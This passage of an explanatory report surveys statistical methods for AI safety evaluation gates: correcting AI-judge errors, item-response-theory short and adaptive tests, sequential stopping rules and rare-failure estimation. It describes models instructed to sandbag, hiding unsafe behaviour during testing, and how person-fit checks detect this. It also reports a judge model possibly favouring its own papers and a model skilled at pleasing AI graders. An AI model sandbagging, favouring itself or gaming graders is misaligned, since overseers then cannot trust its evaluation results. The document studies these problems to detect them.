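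The judges in this experiment were poor. Their sensitivity and specificity summed to between 1.14 and 1.46, where 1 is chance and 2 is a perfect judge. By the variance formula, tuned PPI would save only about 2% of the human labels with the worst judge and 20% with the best. Most of its advantage over the other corrections therefore came from giving a bad judge little weight.

Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, found a larger benefit from a model judge when estimating the share of the top four product search results that were relevant. Adding 60,000 queries graded by Claude 3 Sonnet to 30 graded by people cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about as much as having people grade 18 more queries would have. The 60,000 model grades cost $946. Using only 3,000 model-graded queries, or 100 for each human-graded one, gave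 nearly the same precision.

Another approach assumes only that the judge's errors stay within certain bounds. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) use human labels to estimate plausible ranges for the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate. They then find the violation rate that best fits all the human and automated grades while keeping the sensitivity and false-alarm rate within those ranges. Ruling out implausible values makes the estimate less variable when human labels are scarce. On datasets of toxic comments and unsafe answers, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as tuned PPI. When they grouped the items by the judge's confidence and applied the method to each group, the reduction reached about 30%.

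These gains are modest and carry a risk that PPI does not. If the bounds are wrong, the estimate is biased, and more data will not remove the bias. Shen and colleagues' theory for fixed assumptions implies that, at a violation rate of 1%, a small error in the false-alarm rate biases the estimate 99 times as much as an equal error in the sensitivity.

A simpler option for a cautious gate is to use only the worst case within the bounds. If the specificity is between 0.97 and 0.99 and the sensitivity is between 0.85 and 0.95, a reported rate of 2.88% means the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 2.2%, before accounting for sampling error. A gate with a 3% limit could therefore pass the model, but one with a 1% limit could not.

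### What breaks the corrections

A developer in a hurry will want to reuse the calibration set from its last model, since collecting a new one takes people's time. With PPI, reusing the set gives a wrong estimate if the violation rate has changed. Suppose the old model violated the rule 1% of the time and the new one does so 5% of the time. The example judge reports 6.4%, and subtracting the old average error of 1.88 points gives 4.5%, which is too low. The rate correction still gives exactly 5%, which Lee and colleagues present as its main advantage, but only if the judge is as good at grading the new model as it was at grading the old one.

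Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case where that assumption failed badly. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions, and Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as judge and one calibration set for both models, the rate correction made Gemma 3 look 33 points less accurate, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. The uncorrected grades were also wrong, but by less, putting Gemma 3 behind by 12.7 points. The judge's accuracy was close to chance on Gemma 3's answers and much better on Qwen 2.5's. Tuned PPI, with calibration data from each model, correctly put Gemma 3 ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

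Fiedler recommends reporting *S* + *C* − 1 for each model, with a confidence interval, and drawing weaker conclusions when it is low or differs between models. This is a useful warning sign, but a good value does not guarantee an accurate comparison. On mathematics questions, the value looked fairly good and the two models were practically tied, yet the shared calibration still put Gemma 3 between 6 and 9 points behind, with intervals that excluded a tie. For a gate that compares a new model with an old one, the safe course is to label fresh transcripts from the new model, which uses up part of the time the judge saved.

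Errors that the judge shares with the target model are more worrying because they make the target look safer than it is. If both come from the same model family, the judge may overlook the mistakes that the target tends to make. Suppose the example judge catches 90% of the old model's violations but only 45% of the new one's. At a true violation rate of 1%, it flags 2.43% of transcripts, and correcting that figure with the judge's error rates on the old model gives 0.49%, about half the true rate. Human labels on the new model's transcripts could reveal this, but a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about ten violations from which to estimate the judge's new catch rate.

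In a Carnegie Mellon study, according to a November 2026 report by Inc. Russia, nine AI systems attempted 15 open scientific problems, and one of the nine, GPT-6 Astra, judged the resulting 135 papers. It found no violations in 11 of its own 15 papers, six of GPT-5.6 Sol's and four of Claude Opus 5.5's. It found at least one in every paper by the other six systems. GPT-6 Astra may have been the best contestant, but its own grades cannot show whether it was or whether it favoured its own work. Training could also teach a model to please judges from any model family. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, though this is his impression, not a measurement.

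All of these methods assume the human labels are correct. If people overlook three in ten of the subtler violations, every correction in the table will converge on 0.7% instead of the true 1%, and more labels will only narrow the interval around 0.7%.

### Grading answers and judging research

For many violations, careful people can agree on the facts. For example, they can check the record of a model's actions to see whether it falsified the data labels. Experts disagree on other questions in safety work, such as whether an experiment is worth running or whether its design supports the conclusion. If AI systems could answer those questions reliably, developers could automate much of the design and analysis of tests as well as the grading.

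In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well models judge proposals for safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and recruited ten safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. In each of the benchmark's 92 pairs of proposals, one researcher scored the two at least two points apart and was strongly confident after the discussion. The model has to pick the proposal that this researcher preferred.

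The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it in 60% of pairs, against an estimated 77% for other researchers. With so few pairs, the uncertainty is about 10 points either way, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. The other models, including some near the top on general benchmarks, were not distinguishable from guessing. Fable 5 improved with more reasoning, from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort, and Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with researchers.

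Part of the failure came from models' tendency to favour the proposal that answered the research question more directly, although the instructions told them not to. This affected the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the other 74 pairs, which implies that it got only about a quarter of these 18 right. Hiding the question raised accuracy on the 18 pairs by 17 points. Baig and colleagues also found that swapping the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated preference by up to 25 points.

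The human benchmark is noisy too. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another on 53% of pairs, barely more than chance. After discussion, agreement reached 68% for strongly confident scores, and 77% only after the filter for a large gap in scores. A reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, while the model used little computation and could not search the web. More effort on both sides might change the result. The labels would still record what researchers prefer, which may differ from what turns out to work.

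Outside safety research, experts seem to disagree just as much. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), three graduate students with reviewing experience compared model-written proposals with ones derived from published papers. All three agreed on 5% to 12% of pairs, about as often as if each had chosen win, tie or loss at random.

Some judges fail by approving nearly everything. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, recognised all of the proposals that experts considered sound but only 5.4% of the unsound ones. Harsher instructions raised its recognition of unsound proposals to 55.6% but lowered its recognition of sound ones to 74.4%. Using a judge like this to decide which test plans go ahead would be dangerous, because under the ordinary instructions it would approve nearly every flawed plan. The rate correction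 could not fix this either, because it would have to divide by 0.054, which multiplies any error in the reported rate about eighteenfold.

The Carnegie Mellon study found a similar divide within a single judge, GPT-6 Astra. The scientists agreed with it every time about the direction of the research, but only about two-thirds of the time about the scientific quality. A team can measure a judge's errors on a few hundred or a few thousand labels and subtract them, but only where experts agree. If experts disagree, the team has no firm labels to calibrate against, so automating the judgement would save time but the team couldn't tell how many false passes it added.

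## Getting the same score from fewer tests

The need for human labels limits how much time an AI judge can save, but a team can also save time by giving the target model fewer items, which leaves fewer answers to generate and grade. Many benchmarks allow this because their items overlap heavily. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on the subject and cites studies of three popular benchmarks in which fewer than 20% of the items gave results close to those of the full set.

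Most researchers in this field check whether a short test ranks models in the same order as the full one, but the people who run a safety gate usually need to know whether a single model's risk is below a limit.

### What makes an item informative

Item response theory comes from human exams, where examiners often have to compare candidates who answered different questions. It gives each test-taker an ability, written θ, and each item a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*. In the two-parameter version, the probability that the test-taker passes the item is

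*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where exp(*x*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, count a safe answer as a pass. In their work θ therefore measures how safely a model behaves, and a difficult item is one on which even fairly safe models tend to misbehave.

A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. The item's discrimination, *a*, sets how quickly that chance changes as ability moves above or below the difficulty. If *a* is 2, a model half a unit above the difficulty passes 73% of the time and one half a unit below passes 27% of the time. If *a* is 0.5, the figures are 56% and 44%, so the item does little to distinguish the two models.

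Statisticians measure how much an answer narrows down θ by its Fisher information, which here is

*a*²*P*(1 − *P*)

An item's information is largest when *P* is 0.5. At this value, an item with *a* = 2 carries 4 × 0.25 = 1 unit of information, and an item with *a* = 0.5 carries 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 units, one-sixteenth as much. An item that the model is almost sure to pass carries little information even if its discrimination is high. At *P* = 0.99, the item with *a* = 2 carries about 0.04 units.

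Information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. A standard error of 0.2 therefore requires 25 units of information. At the 50% point, an evaluator could get that from 25 items with *a* = 2 or from 400 items with *a* = 0.5.

To estimate *a* and *b*, researchers need many earlier models' answers to every item, and even then the estimates can be unreliable. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) split their models into two halves, used one half to pick the 25 most discriminating items, and measured those items' discrimination again on the other half. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination, because many had looked good by luck. When the team added assumptions that pull extreme estimates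 towards typical values, the items kept 68%.

### Adaptive tests and fixed short tests

An adaptive test chooses each item based on the model's earlier answers. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, ATLAS. It starts with an ability estimate of zero and gives the model the item closest to that in difficulty. After each answer it updates the estimate, which rises after a pass and falls after a failure. It then calculates how much information each remaining item would provide at the new estimate and picks one at random from the top five, to avoid relying too heavily on one type of item. The test stops when the standard error of the ability estimate falls below a target, but it always gives at least 30 items and at most 500.

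An adaptive test soon settles on items that the model has about an even chance of passing. The raw pass rate therefore drifts towards 50% for safe and dangerous models alike, and is useless as a score. Evaluators have to use the ability estimate instead, or convert it into a predicted score on the full benchmark by averaging the model's estimated chances of passing each item.

On HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning, ATLAS needed an average of 41 of the 5,600 items. Its predicted scores were off by an average of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for a random sample of 100 items. On another benchmark, WinoGrande, ATLAS was off by 4.8 points with 70 items, and a random sample of 100 was off by 4.9. Most of the saving came from redundancy in the benchmarks, which random sampling also benefits from. Careful selection roughly halved the number of items still needed.

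Ling and colleagues point out that adaptive tests can also take longer to finish, because the system must receive each answer before it can choose the next item. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks of two hours each and the team can run 200 at once. The full benchmark takes 10 hours. An adaptive test of 50 tasks, run one after another, takes 100 hours, although it uses 95% less compute. Adaptive tests would therefore be more suitable for an outside tester whose traffic the developer caps than for a developer with plenty of computers.

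A fixed short test avoids the delay. Researchers choose the items once, using earlier models' answers, and give every new model the same items all at once. In one of Spagliardi and colleagues' methods, researchers build the test one item at a time, always adding the item that most reduces the total standard error across the earlier models. Some items will be too easy or too hard for a new model, so a fixed test usually needs to be somewhat longer than an adaptive one. But everyone can see which items each model was given, and two models' results are easy to compare.

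### Results on safety benchmarks

Spagliardi and colleagues tried these methods on six safety benchmarks, using answers from 29 to 82 models. They repeatedly set aside ten models, estimated item parameters from the rest, and checked whether a short test ranked the ten in the same order as the full benchmark. They measured agreement by Spearman correlation and looked for the shortest adaptive test that reached 0.90.

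| Benchmark | Full length | Adaptive items needed for 0.90 | Agreement of a random sample of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | Not reached with 3,000 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |

Where adaptive testing reached 0.90, it needed 80% to 99.9% fewer items, and the fixed tests saved nearly as many. But on HarmBench, a random sample of the same size did slightly better, and on SafetyBench, random samples reached 0.90 with about 556 items, while the adaptive test had reached only 0.82 with 3,000. On AIR-Bench, the selected items lost their lead once the test had about 50 items, less than 1% of the benchmark. At that size, a random sample ranked the models about as well.

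A short test can also reach a correlation of 0.90 while making errors that would matter at a gate. If it ranks the least safe of ten models as only the fourth least safe and keeps the other nine in order, the correlation is still 0.93. Even if a six-item test ranks models correctly by their general tendency to comply with harmful requests, it leaves almost all of the 314 risk categories in AIR-Bench untested.

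Shorter tests would also have saved little time. Spagliardi and colleagues ran SafetyBench and WMDP in full on 29 models in about a day for roughly $100, so even a perfect short test would have saved less than $4 per model. The tests that delay a gate are mostly long tasks in which the model uses tools, which this study did not include.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran a larger study of 192 models on eight benchmarks and found that three underlying traits explained 77% of the differences between models' abilities, while a single trait explained 47%. The first trait was how strictly a model refuses requests, and the second was truthfulness. The third, which they call contextual harm, linked AdvBench with a benchmark of health questions. Some of their statistical checks favoured two traits, so the exact number is less certain than the conclusion that there is more than one.

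On three of the eight benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen items were enough to estimate the full score, which cut the number of items by 97% to 99%. The errors were 18% to 34% lower than with ten random items. This advantage shrank quickly as the tests got longer. With 50 items, random samples matched or beat adaptive ones on five of the eight benchmarks.

Reversing one benchmark's score before averaging helped more than any method of choosing items. That benchmark rewards answering harmless requests, and models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so models that score well on the other benchmarks tend to score badly on it. When the team averaged all eight scores unchanged, the two effects partly cancelled out, and 25 random items recovered the resulting ranking with a correlation of 0.65. Reversing the score raised the correlation to 0.82. Developers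 who want a shorter test should therefore decide what the score is meant to measure before they choose the items.

### Detecting a model that hides its behaviour

Item response theory also gives a probability for each pattern of answers. A model that fails easy items and passes hard ones has an unlikely pattern, even if its total score looks normal. Examiners use person-fit statistics, which measure how unlikely a pattern is, to look for cheating and careless answers.

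Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried an alarm on models that they had told to sandbag, or hide their normal behaviour during a test. They used a system prompt to tell each model that it was under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible, so that it would look safer than it was. Depending on the run, the model was to be cautious on every item, only in its weakest category of harm, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. The team set the alarm so that it would also flag 10% of ordinary models.

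The alarm caught 28 of 31 runs in which the model was cautious only in its weakest category and 29 of 30 runs with a trigger phrase. It caught only 11 of 31 runs in which the model was cautious throughout, because such a model looks like one that really is safer. A second check, which compares the model's ability on 40 items with an earlier estimate for the same model, caught 84% of those runs. A new model has no earlier estimate, although a version saved during training might provide one.

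The person-fit check needs no earlier record of the model, but its item parameters and alarm level come from many other models' answers. It did well against selective sandbagging, but a 10% false-alarm rate is high. If one model in 20 sandbagged selectively, about two-thirds of the alarms would be false, and each would take the team time to investigate. The models were also following a simple instruction, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not test models trained to evade the check. A model that recognises tests on its own might vary its answers in ways that are harder to detect.

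Using the check may also mean giving up some of the savings from adaptive testing. The experiments used 196 items, or 100 in a shorter version. An adaptive test favours items that the model has an even chance of getting right. Neither a right nor a wrong answer to these is surprising, so the test collects little evidence of an odd pattern. A team looking for sandbagging should include some items that the model ought to find very easy and some very hard.

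### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so evaluators often run every item several times. Some of these repeats add almost no information. The AI Security Institute's optstop, which works with its Inspect toolkit, monitors results during a run and stops early when more trials are unlikely to change the estimate much. It needs no parameters from earlier models.

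Optstop's main rule, explained in *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), uses a credible interval, which is a range that contains the true rate with a stated probability, given the data and some assumptions made beforehand. By default, optstop ends a test when the 97% interval is less than five percentage points wide, for example from 38% to 42%. It applies a similar rule to single items, so an item that produces the same result every time soon drops out. Optstop also ends the test if the interval is still too wide but has almost stopped shrinking.

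A long run of failures also produces a narrow interval, so a test of a dangerous capability could stop before the model's first success. To reduce this risk, when the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the threshold. The actual interval then has to be less than one percentage point wide.

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, which combined three types of score with low, middling and high performance. Each setting had about 2,000 trials, with 200 items repeated ten times. The models completed every trial while optstop recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials, and the scores at those points differed from the full scores by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most.

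The savings depend on how much testing was originally planned, and a test with fewer repeats has less to cut. They also came partly from leaving items out. In the setting that stopped earliest, the model had answered only 54 of the 200 items. If the most dangerous tasks came last, the test might end before reaching them, so the items have to be in random order. Inspect does not shuffle them by default.

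None of the nine settings triggered the extra caution, because the lowest success rate was about 5%, so Pilditch examined it in a simulation. With a true success rate of 0.65%, the ordinary rule stopped after 120 trials and gave an estimate of 2.7%, about four times the true rate. The cautious rule stopped after 910 trials and gave an estimate of 0.8%. But the simulation applied the caution to any estimate below 10%, whereas the default threshold is 1%. With the default, an estimate of 2.7% would probably have been too high to trigger the caution, and the test would still have stopped at 120 trials. A team that tests for rare capabilities should consider raising the threshold.

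A narrow interval can also miss the true rate. In another set of simulations, Pilditch found that optstop's 94% intervals for pass-or-fail scores contained the true rate only about 80% of the time, and never when it was exactly 0% or 100%. The misses at 0% are less alarming than they sound, because the method always gives a rate slightly above zero and so errs towards finding a capability.

These simulations used fixed numbers of trials, so early stopping did not cause the misses. Pilditch states that optstop guarantees an interval's width but not how often it contains the true value. That may be enough for a survey of what models can do. At a gate, an interval that misses the true value can mean a false pass, so a team should either require a much wider margin or use intervals with a proven error rate.

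### Why repeated checks need a different interval

The usual 95% confidence interval assumes that the evaluator chose the number of trials in advance. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the interval's 95% guarantee can fail when the evaluator repeatedly checks the results to decide when to stop. Each check is another chance for the interval to miss the true rate. The chance that at least one interval misses is about 14% with five evenly spaced checks and about 19% with ten. If the evaluator stops as soon as an interval lies entirely below the gate's limit, the test is especially likely to end on one of these misses.

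Bayesian statisticians, and Pilditch, reply that the reason for stopping doesn't affect the probability that the true rate lies in a credible interval, because that probability depends only on the data and the prior assumptions. This argument is sound if the assumptions are right. But people who run a gate also need to know how often the procedure would pass a model that is too dangerous, and that does depend on the stopping rule.

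With anytime-valid intervals, there is a 95% probability that all the intervals in the sequence contain the true rate, so the evaluator can check the interval after each result and stop whenever it seems sensible.

An evaluator can obtain such a guarantee by tracking the money of an imaginary gambler. Suppose the gate's limit is a violation rate of 3% and the gambler starts with $1. Before each transcript is read, the gambler bets half the money that it will be harmless, at odds that would be fair if the true rate were exactly 3%. Each harmless transcript increases the money by about 1.5%, and each violation halves it. If the true rate is 3% or more, the bets are fair at best, so the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching $20, however many transcripts are read. If the evaluator passes the model only when the gambler reaches $20, a model at or above the limit therefore has at most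 a 5% chance of passing.

Reaching $20 takes 196 transcripts if none contains a violation, and each violation adds about 45 more. If the evaluator fixed the number of transcripts in advance, 99 without a violation would be enough. But if one of the 99 did contain a violation, the evaluator could not keep testing until the result looked better. The $20 method needs more transcripts because it allows the evaluator to continue. For limits far below 1%, both methods need a very large number of transcripts.

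To get an interval, the evaluator bets against every possible rate, both that the true rate is higher and that it is lower, and keeps the rates that the bets haven't ruled out. *CELEUS* (2026) estimates how often a model's answers are risky this way, and stops testing when the interval is as narrow as the evaluator requires. Part of its allowance for error covers the difference between the available test cases and the wider population they came from, because otherwise the interval would apply only to the benchmark.

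*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* combines anytime-valid intervals with predictions of the new model's answers, based on the answers of earlier models. The method uses these predictions to choose the next question. Poor predictions make the test longer, but the intervals are designed to stay valid regardless, so the error rate does not rise. This makes the method a safer way to use old data than relying on a fitted ability estimate.

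A gate can save more trials by stopping when the decision is clear than by waiting for the interval to narrow to a set width. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses such a rule to decide whether a model invents facts too often in reply to a given prompt. Sampling stops when the whole interval lies on one side of the limit. If the limit is 3% and the model invents facts 40% of the time, sampling stops after very few trials. An interval from 1% to 5.5% is narrow enough for optstop's default rule, but the team has to continue because it still doesn't know whether the model meets the limit. A model very close to the limit could keep the test going almost indefinitely, so the team also needs a maximum number of trials and a rule that an undecided result is not a pass.

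### What a short test can miss

A short test that reported half of each model's actual violation rate would still rank the models perfectly, but every rate would be wrong. Ling and colleagues warn that a set of items can preserve the overall ranking while distorting the gaps between scores or reversing the order of models with similar scores. They found no share of items that is safe to remove from every benchmark.

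A further problem is that an ability estimate is not a failure rate. As *Position* (2025) explains, two models with the same accuracy can have different abilities if their errors fall on items with different discrimination. Li and colleagues describe two models that both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande but had estimated abilities of 1.2 and 0.6. The first did better on the hard items and the second on the easy ones. This difference may be useful for comparing the models' skill. But if the gate allows a model to break a safety rule in at most 1% of cases, the team needs the failure rate. Converting ability back into a score left average errors of 2 to 5 percentage points on the three benchmarks for which Li and colleagues give the fullest results, which is far too large for checking a 1% limit.

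The item parameters describe how past models behaved, and a new model may behave differently. Li and colleagues estimated the parameters of a science benchmark from models released before May 2024 and applied them to 322 later models. With the strictest stopping rule, the average error in estimated ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 for a random split of models. The error in the predicted score was also higher, at 4.4 points compared with 3.2.

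The loss can be worse when the new models are also more capable. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) fitted several methods to the weaker 50% or 70% of models and tested them on the strongest 30%. Plain random selection beat every other method except one, which also uses a random sample but corrects the estimate with the old models' answers, much as prediction-powered inference uses a judge's grades. When the new models resembled the old ones, both performed worse than the other methods. A gate for a new frontier model is closer to the test on the strongest models, because the new model is more capable than its predecessors.

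Random selection also works well when there is little past data. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) tests a method called BestRand, which chooses among random subsets using a few earlier models. BestRand did better than more elaborate methods when only about five earlier models were available, and about as well as the best of them with hundreds or thousands.

Some researchers go further and predict a model's scores on whole benchmarks without running them. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) does this for 27 models, using only the scores of models released earlier and up to ten of the new model's own scores. Adding a few of the new model's scores improved the predictions more than adding more old models did. Such predictions could help a developer decide which tests to run first. They are a poor substitute for the tests, since a gate exists partly to catch sudden jumps in dangerous skills,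 which predictions based on past patterns may miss.

The most serious gap concerns items that every past model handled alike. These items don't help distinguish those models, so researchers usually remove them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped items with no variation, and Li and colleagues dropped any item that more than 95% of models passed. Spagliardi and colleagues had at most 82 models, so their threshold removed only unanimous items, but their selection rule would rarely choose a nearly unanimous item anyway.

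In a safety benchmark, these can be the items that matter most. Suppose all past models refused a direct request for instructions to make a nerve agent. If a fault in training causes the new model to comply, the full benchmark will reveal the fault, but the short test will miss it because it doesn't include that request. A good score on the remaining items cannot rule out the fault, since the parameters were estimated from models without it.

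A precaution that adds little testing is to run every model on a list of critical items, whatever their statistical value, and on a random sample from the complete benchmark. Suppose the benchmark has 1,000 items, the short test uses 50, and the new model fails 30 items that every earlier model passed. A random sample of 100 items would include at least one of those 30 about 96% of the time, compared with about 26% for a sample of ten. With the larger sample, the team would still run 85% fewer items than the full benchmark requires, and a single failure of this kind would be reason enough to run the rest.

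## Estimating failures too rare to sample

Cutting items from a test makes little difference when the failure is so rare that even the full test would miss it. If a model gives dangerous help once in a million conversations, a benchmark of 5,000 items will almost certainly find nothing. But if the model has a billion conversations a day after release, it will give dangerous help about 1,000 times a day.

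### What a clean run shows

If a model's true failure rate is *U*, the chance that *n* independent trials contain no failures is (1 − *U*)^*n*. After a clean run, an evaluator can rule out, with 95% confidence, every rate at which such a run would have had less than a 5% chance. The highest rate that remains is the one for which (1 − *U*)^*n* = 0.05, so

*U* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

By this approximation, known as the rule of three, 300 trials without a failure support a failure rate below 1%. Supporting a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million such trials, 300 times as many as Apollo ran in its data-label test of GPT-6 Astra.

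The Clopper-Pearson interval extends this reasoning to any number of failures. After *x* failures in *n* trials, the upper end of the 95% interval is the failure rate that would produce *x* or fewer failures 2.5% of the time. The lower end is the rate that would produce *x* or more failures 2.5% of the time, or zero if there were no failures. Ten failures in 10,000 trials give an interval from 0.048% to 0.18%. The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, for any number of trials and any true rate. *CORE-RL* (2026), which presents a way to test AI control policies, uses it for this reason.

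The table gives the approximate number of trials needed to put a one-sided 95% upper limit on the rate.

| Failures seen | To show a rate below 1% | Below 0.1% | Below one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 3,000 | 3 million |
| One | 470 | 4,700 | 4.7 million |
| Two | 630 | 6,300 | 6.3 million |

Because this test doesn't use anytime-valid intervals, the evaluator has to fix the number of trials in advance and cannot move down a row after seeing a failure.

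The trials also have to be independent, and *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) warns that test cases with a common origin may not be. Suppose a team writes 30 prompts and makes ten light rewordings of each. In the worst case, 300 trials without a failure give no more evidence than 30 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 9.5% instead of 1%.

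### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Each trial so far has produced only a pass or a fail. But a model's answers to the same prompt vary, so two prompts that both draw a refusal in testing can carry very different risks. One might draw a harmful answer once in a thousand tries and the other once in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability. They use the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest in a much larger set of prompts.

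They first convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

*ψ* = −log(−log *p*)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, suggests a simple pattern among the highest scores. If *S* is the share of prompts that score at least *ψ*, then log *S* falls roughly along a straight line:

log *S* = *aψ* + *b*

Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. In a set of *n* prompts, the worst prompt should be about a 1-in-*n* case, so they set *S* to 1/*n* and solve for the score:

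*ψ* = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*

They then convert this score back into a probability.

Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 prompts, the line gives the 1-in-100 prompt a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the 1-in-1,000 prompt a probability of 10⁻⁴. Making the prompt ten times rarer reduces the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. Because the line is straight, each further tenfold step reduces it by another third, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is therefore 10^−1.78, or about 1.7%, although the worst prompts in the test were near 0.01%.

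To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. In most experiments, they measured the chance that the target model would give one particular harmful sentence, a probability they could calculate without generating any answers.

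The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so the forecasts outside the tenfold range must have been wrong by more than a thousandfold on average. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the prompts, had an average error of about 250-fold and was too low 72% of the time. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

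This reduces the number of prompts a hundredfold, but it doesn't always reduce the computing needed. A real attacker would accept any useful answer, so evaluators would have to sample each prompt many times and count the harmful answers. In a smaller experiment of this kind on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues generated at least 100 answers per prompt, and their estimates were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. But 900 prompts with 100 answers each require 90,000 answers, as many as 90,000 prompts asked once each.

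### Sampling from a less safe model

Importance sampling reduces the number of answers needed for each prompt. Evaluators take answers from a less safe version of the target model, which misbehaves often, and give each answer a weight to correct for the difference between the models. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the target's rate of harmful answers to a prompt as

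(1/*k*) × the sum of *h*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over *k* sampled answers

Here *h*(*x*) is 1 if a judge finds answer *x* harmful and 0 otherwise, *p*(*x*) is the probability that the target would give exactly that answer, and *q*(*x*) is the probability that the less safe model would. The ratio *p*/*q* is the answer's weight.

Suppose a prompt has only two harmful answers. The target gives answer A 0.02% of the time and answer B 0.08% of the time, for a total rate of 0.1%. The less safe model gives A 10% of the time and B 40%, so both have a weight of 0.002. Among 100 answers from this model, about 50 will be harmful, and the estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 100, or 0.1%. Its standard error is about a tenth of the rate. Sampling the target directly would take about 100,000 answers to reach the same precision.

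Now suppose the less safe model gives A 50% of the time but B only 0.1% of the time. The weight of A falls to 0.0004 and the weight of B rises to 0.8. In about 90% of runs of 100 answers, B never appears, and the estimate is about 0.02%, a fifth of the true rate. In most of the other runs, B appears once, which raises the estimate to about 0.82%. The average over many runs is still correct, but almost every run gives an estimate that is far off. The low estimates also look precise, with a standard error of about 0.002%, because B, with its large weight, is missing from the sample.

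Angell and colleagues make the less safe model by activation steering, which changes the numbers a model computes while processing text (its activations). They find a direction associated with refusal by comparing the target's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, then partly remove that direction. Stronger steering produces more harmful answers but also makes the two models differ more, which can create huge weights. To limit this, the researchers can blend in the target's own word probabilities or switch back to the target after the first few words. They choose the settings using a tenth of the prompts.

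Researchers tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests, without trying to bypass safeguards. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its single most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to give estimates close to those from 10,000 direct samples. It could estimate rates near one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

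The main comparison leaves out requests for which the 10,000 direct samples contained no harmful answer, so it does not test the method on the rarest failures. The method also requires the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), which outside testers often cannot access.

Errors by the judge can distort the estimate more here than in ordinary sampling. Suppose the true rate is 0.01% and the judge wrongly flags one harmless refusal among 500 answers. If both models are equally likely to give that refusal, it has a weight of 1 and adds 0.2 percentage points to the estimate, which is 20 times the true rate. People should therefore read the flagged answers with the largest weights.

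### Estimating from a model's activations

Importance sampling still has to find examples of the failure. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) also tried to estimate a failure's probability without finding any examples, which is part of what they call low-probability estimation. Their models had one, two or four layers and were far smaller than commercial ones. The rare event was the model choosing a particular token (a word or piece of a word) after a random string of a given type, such as a fragment of Python code.

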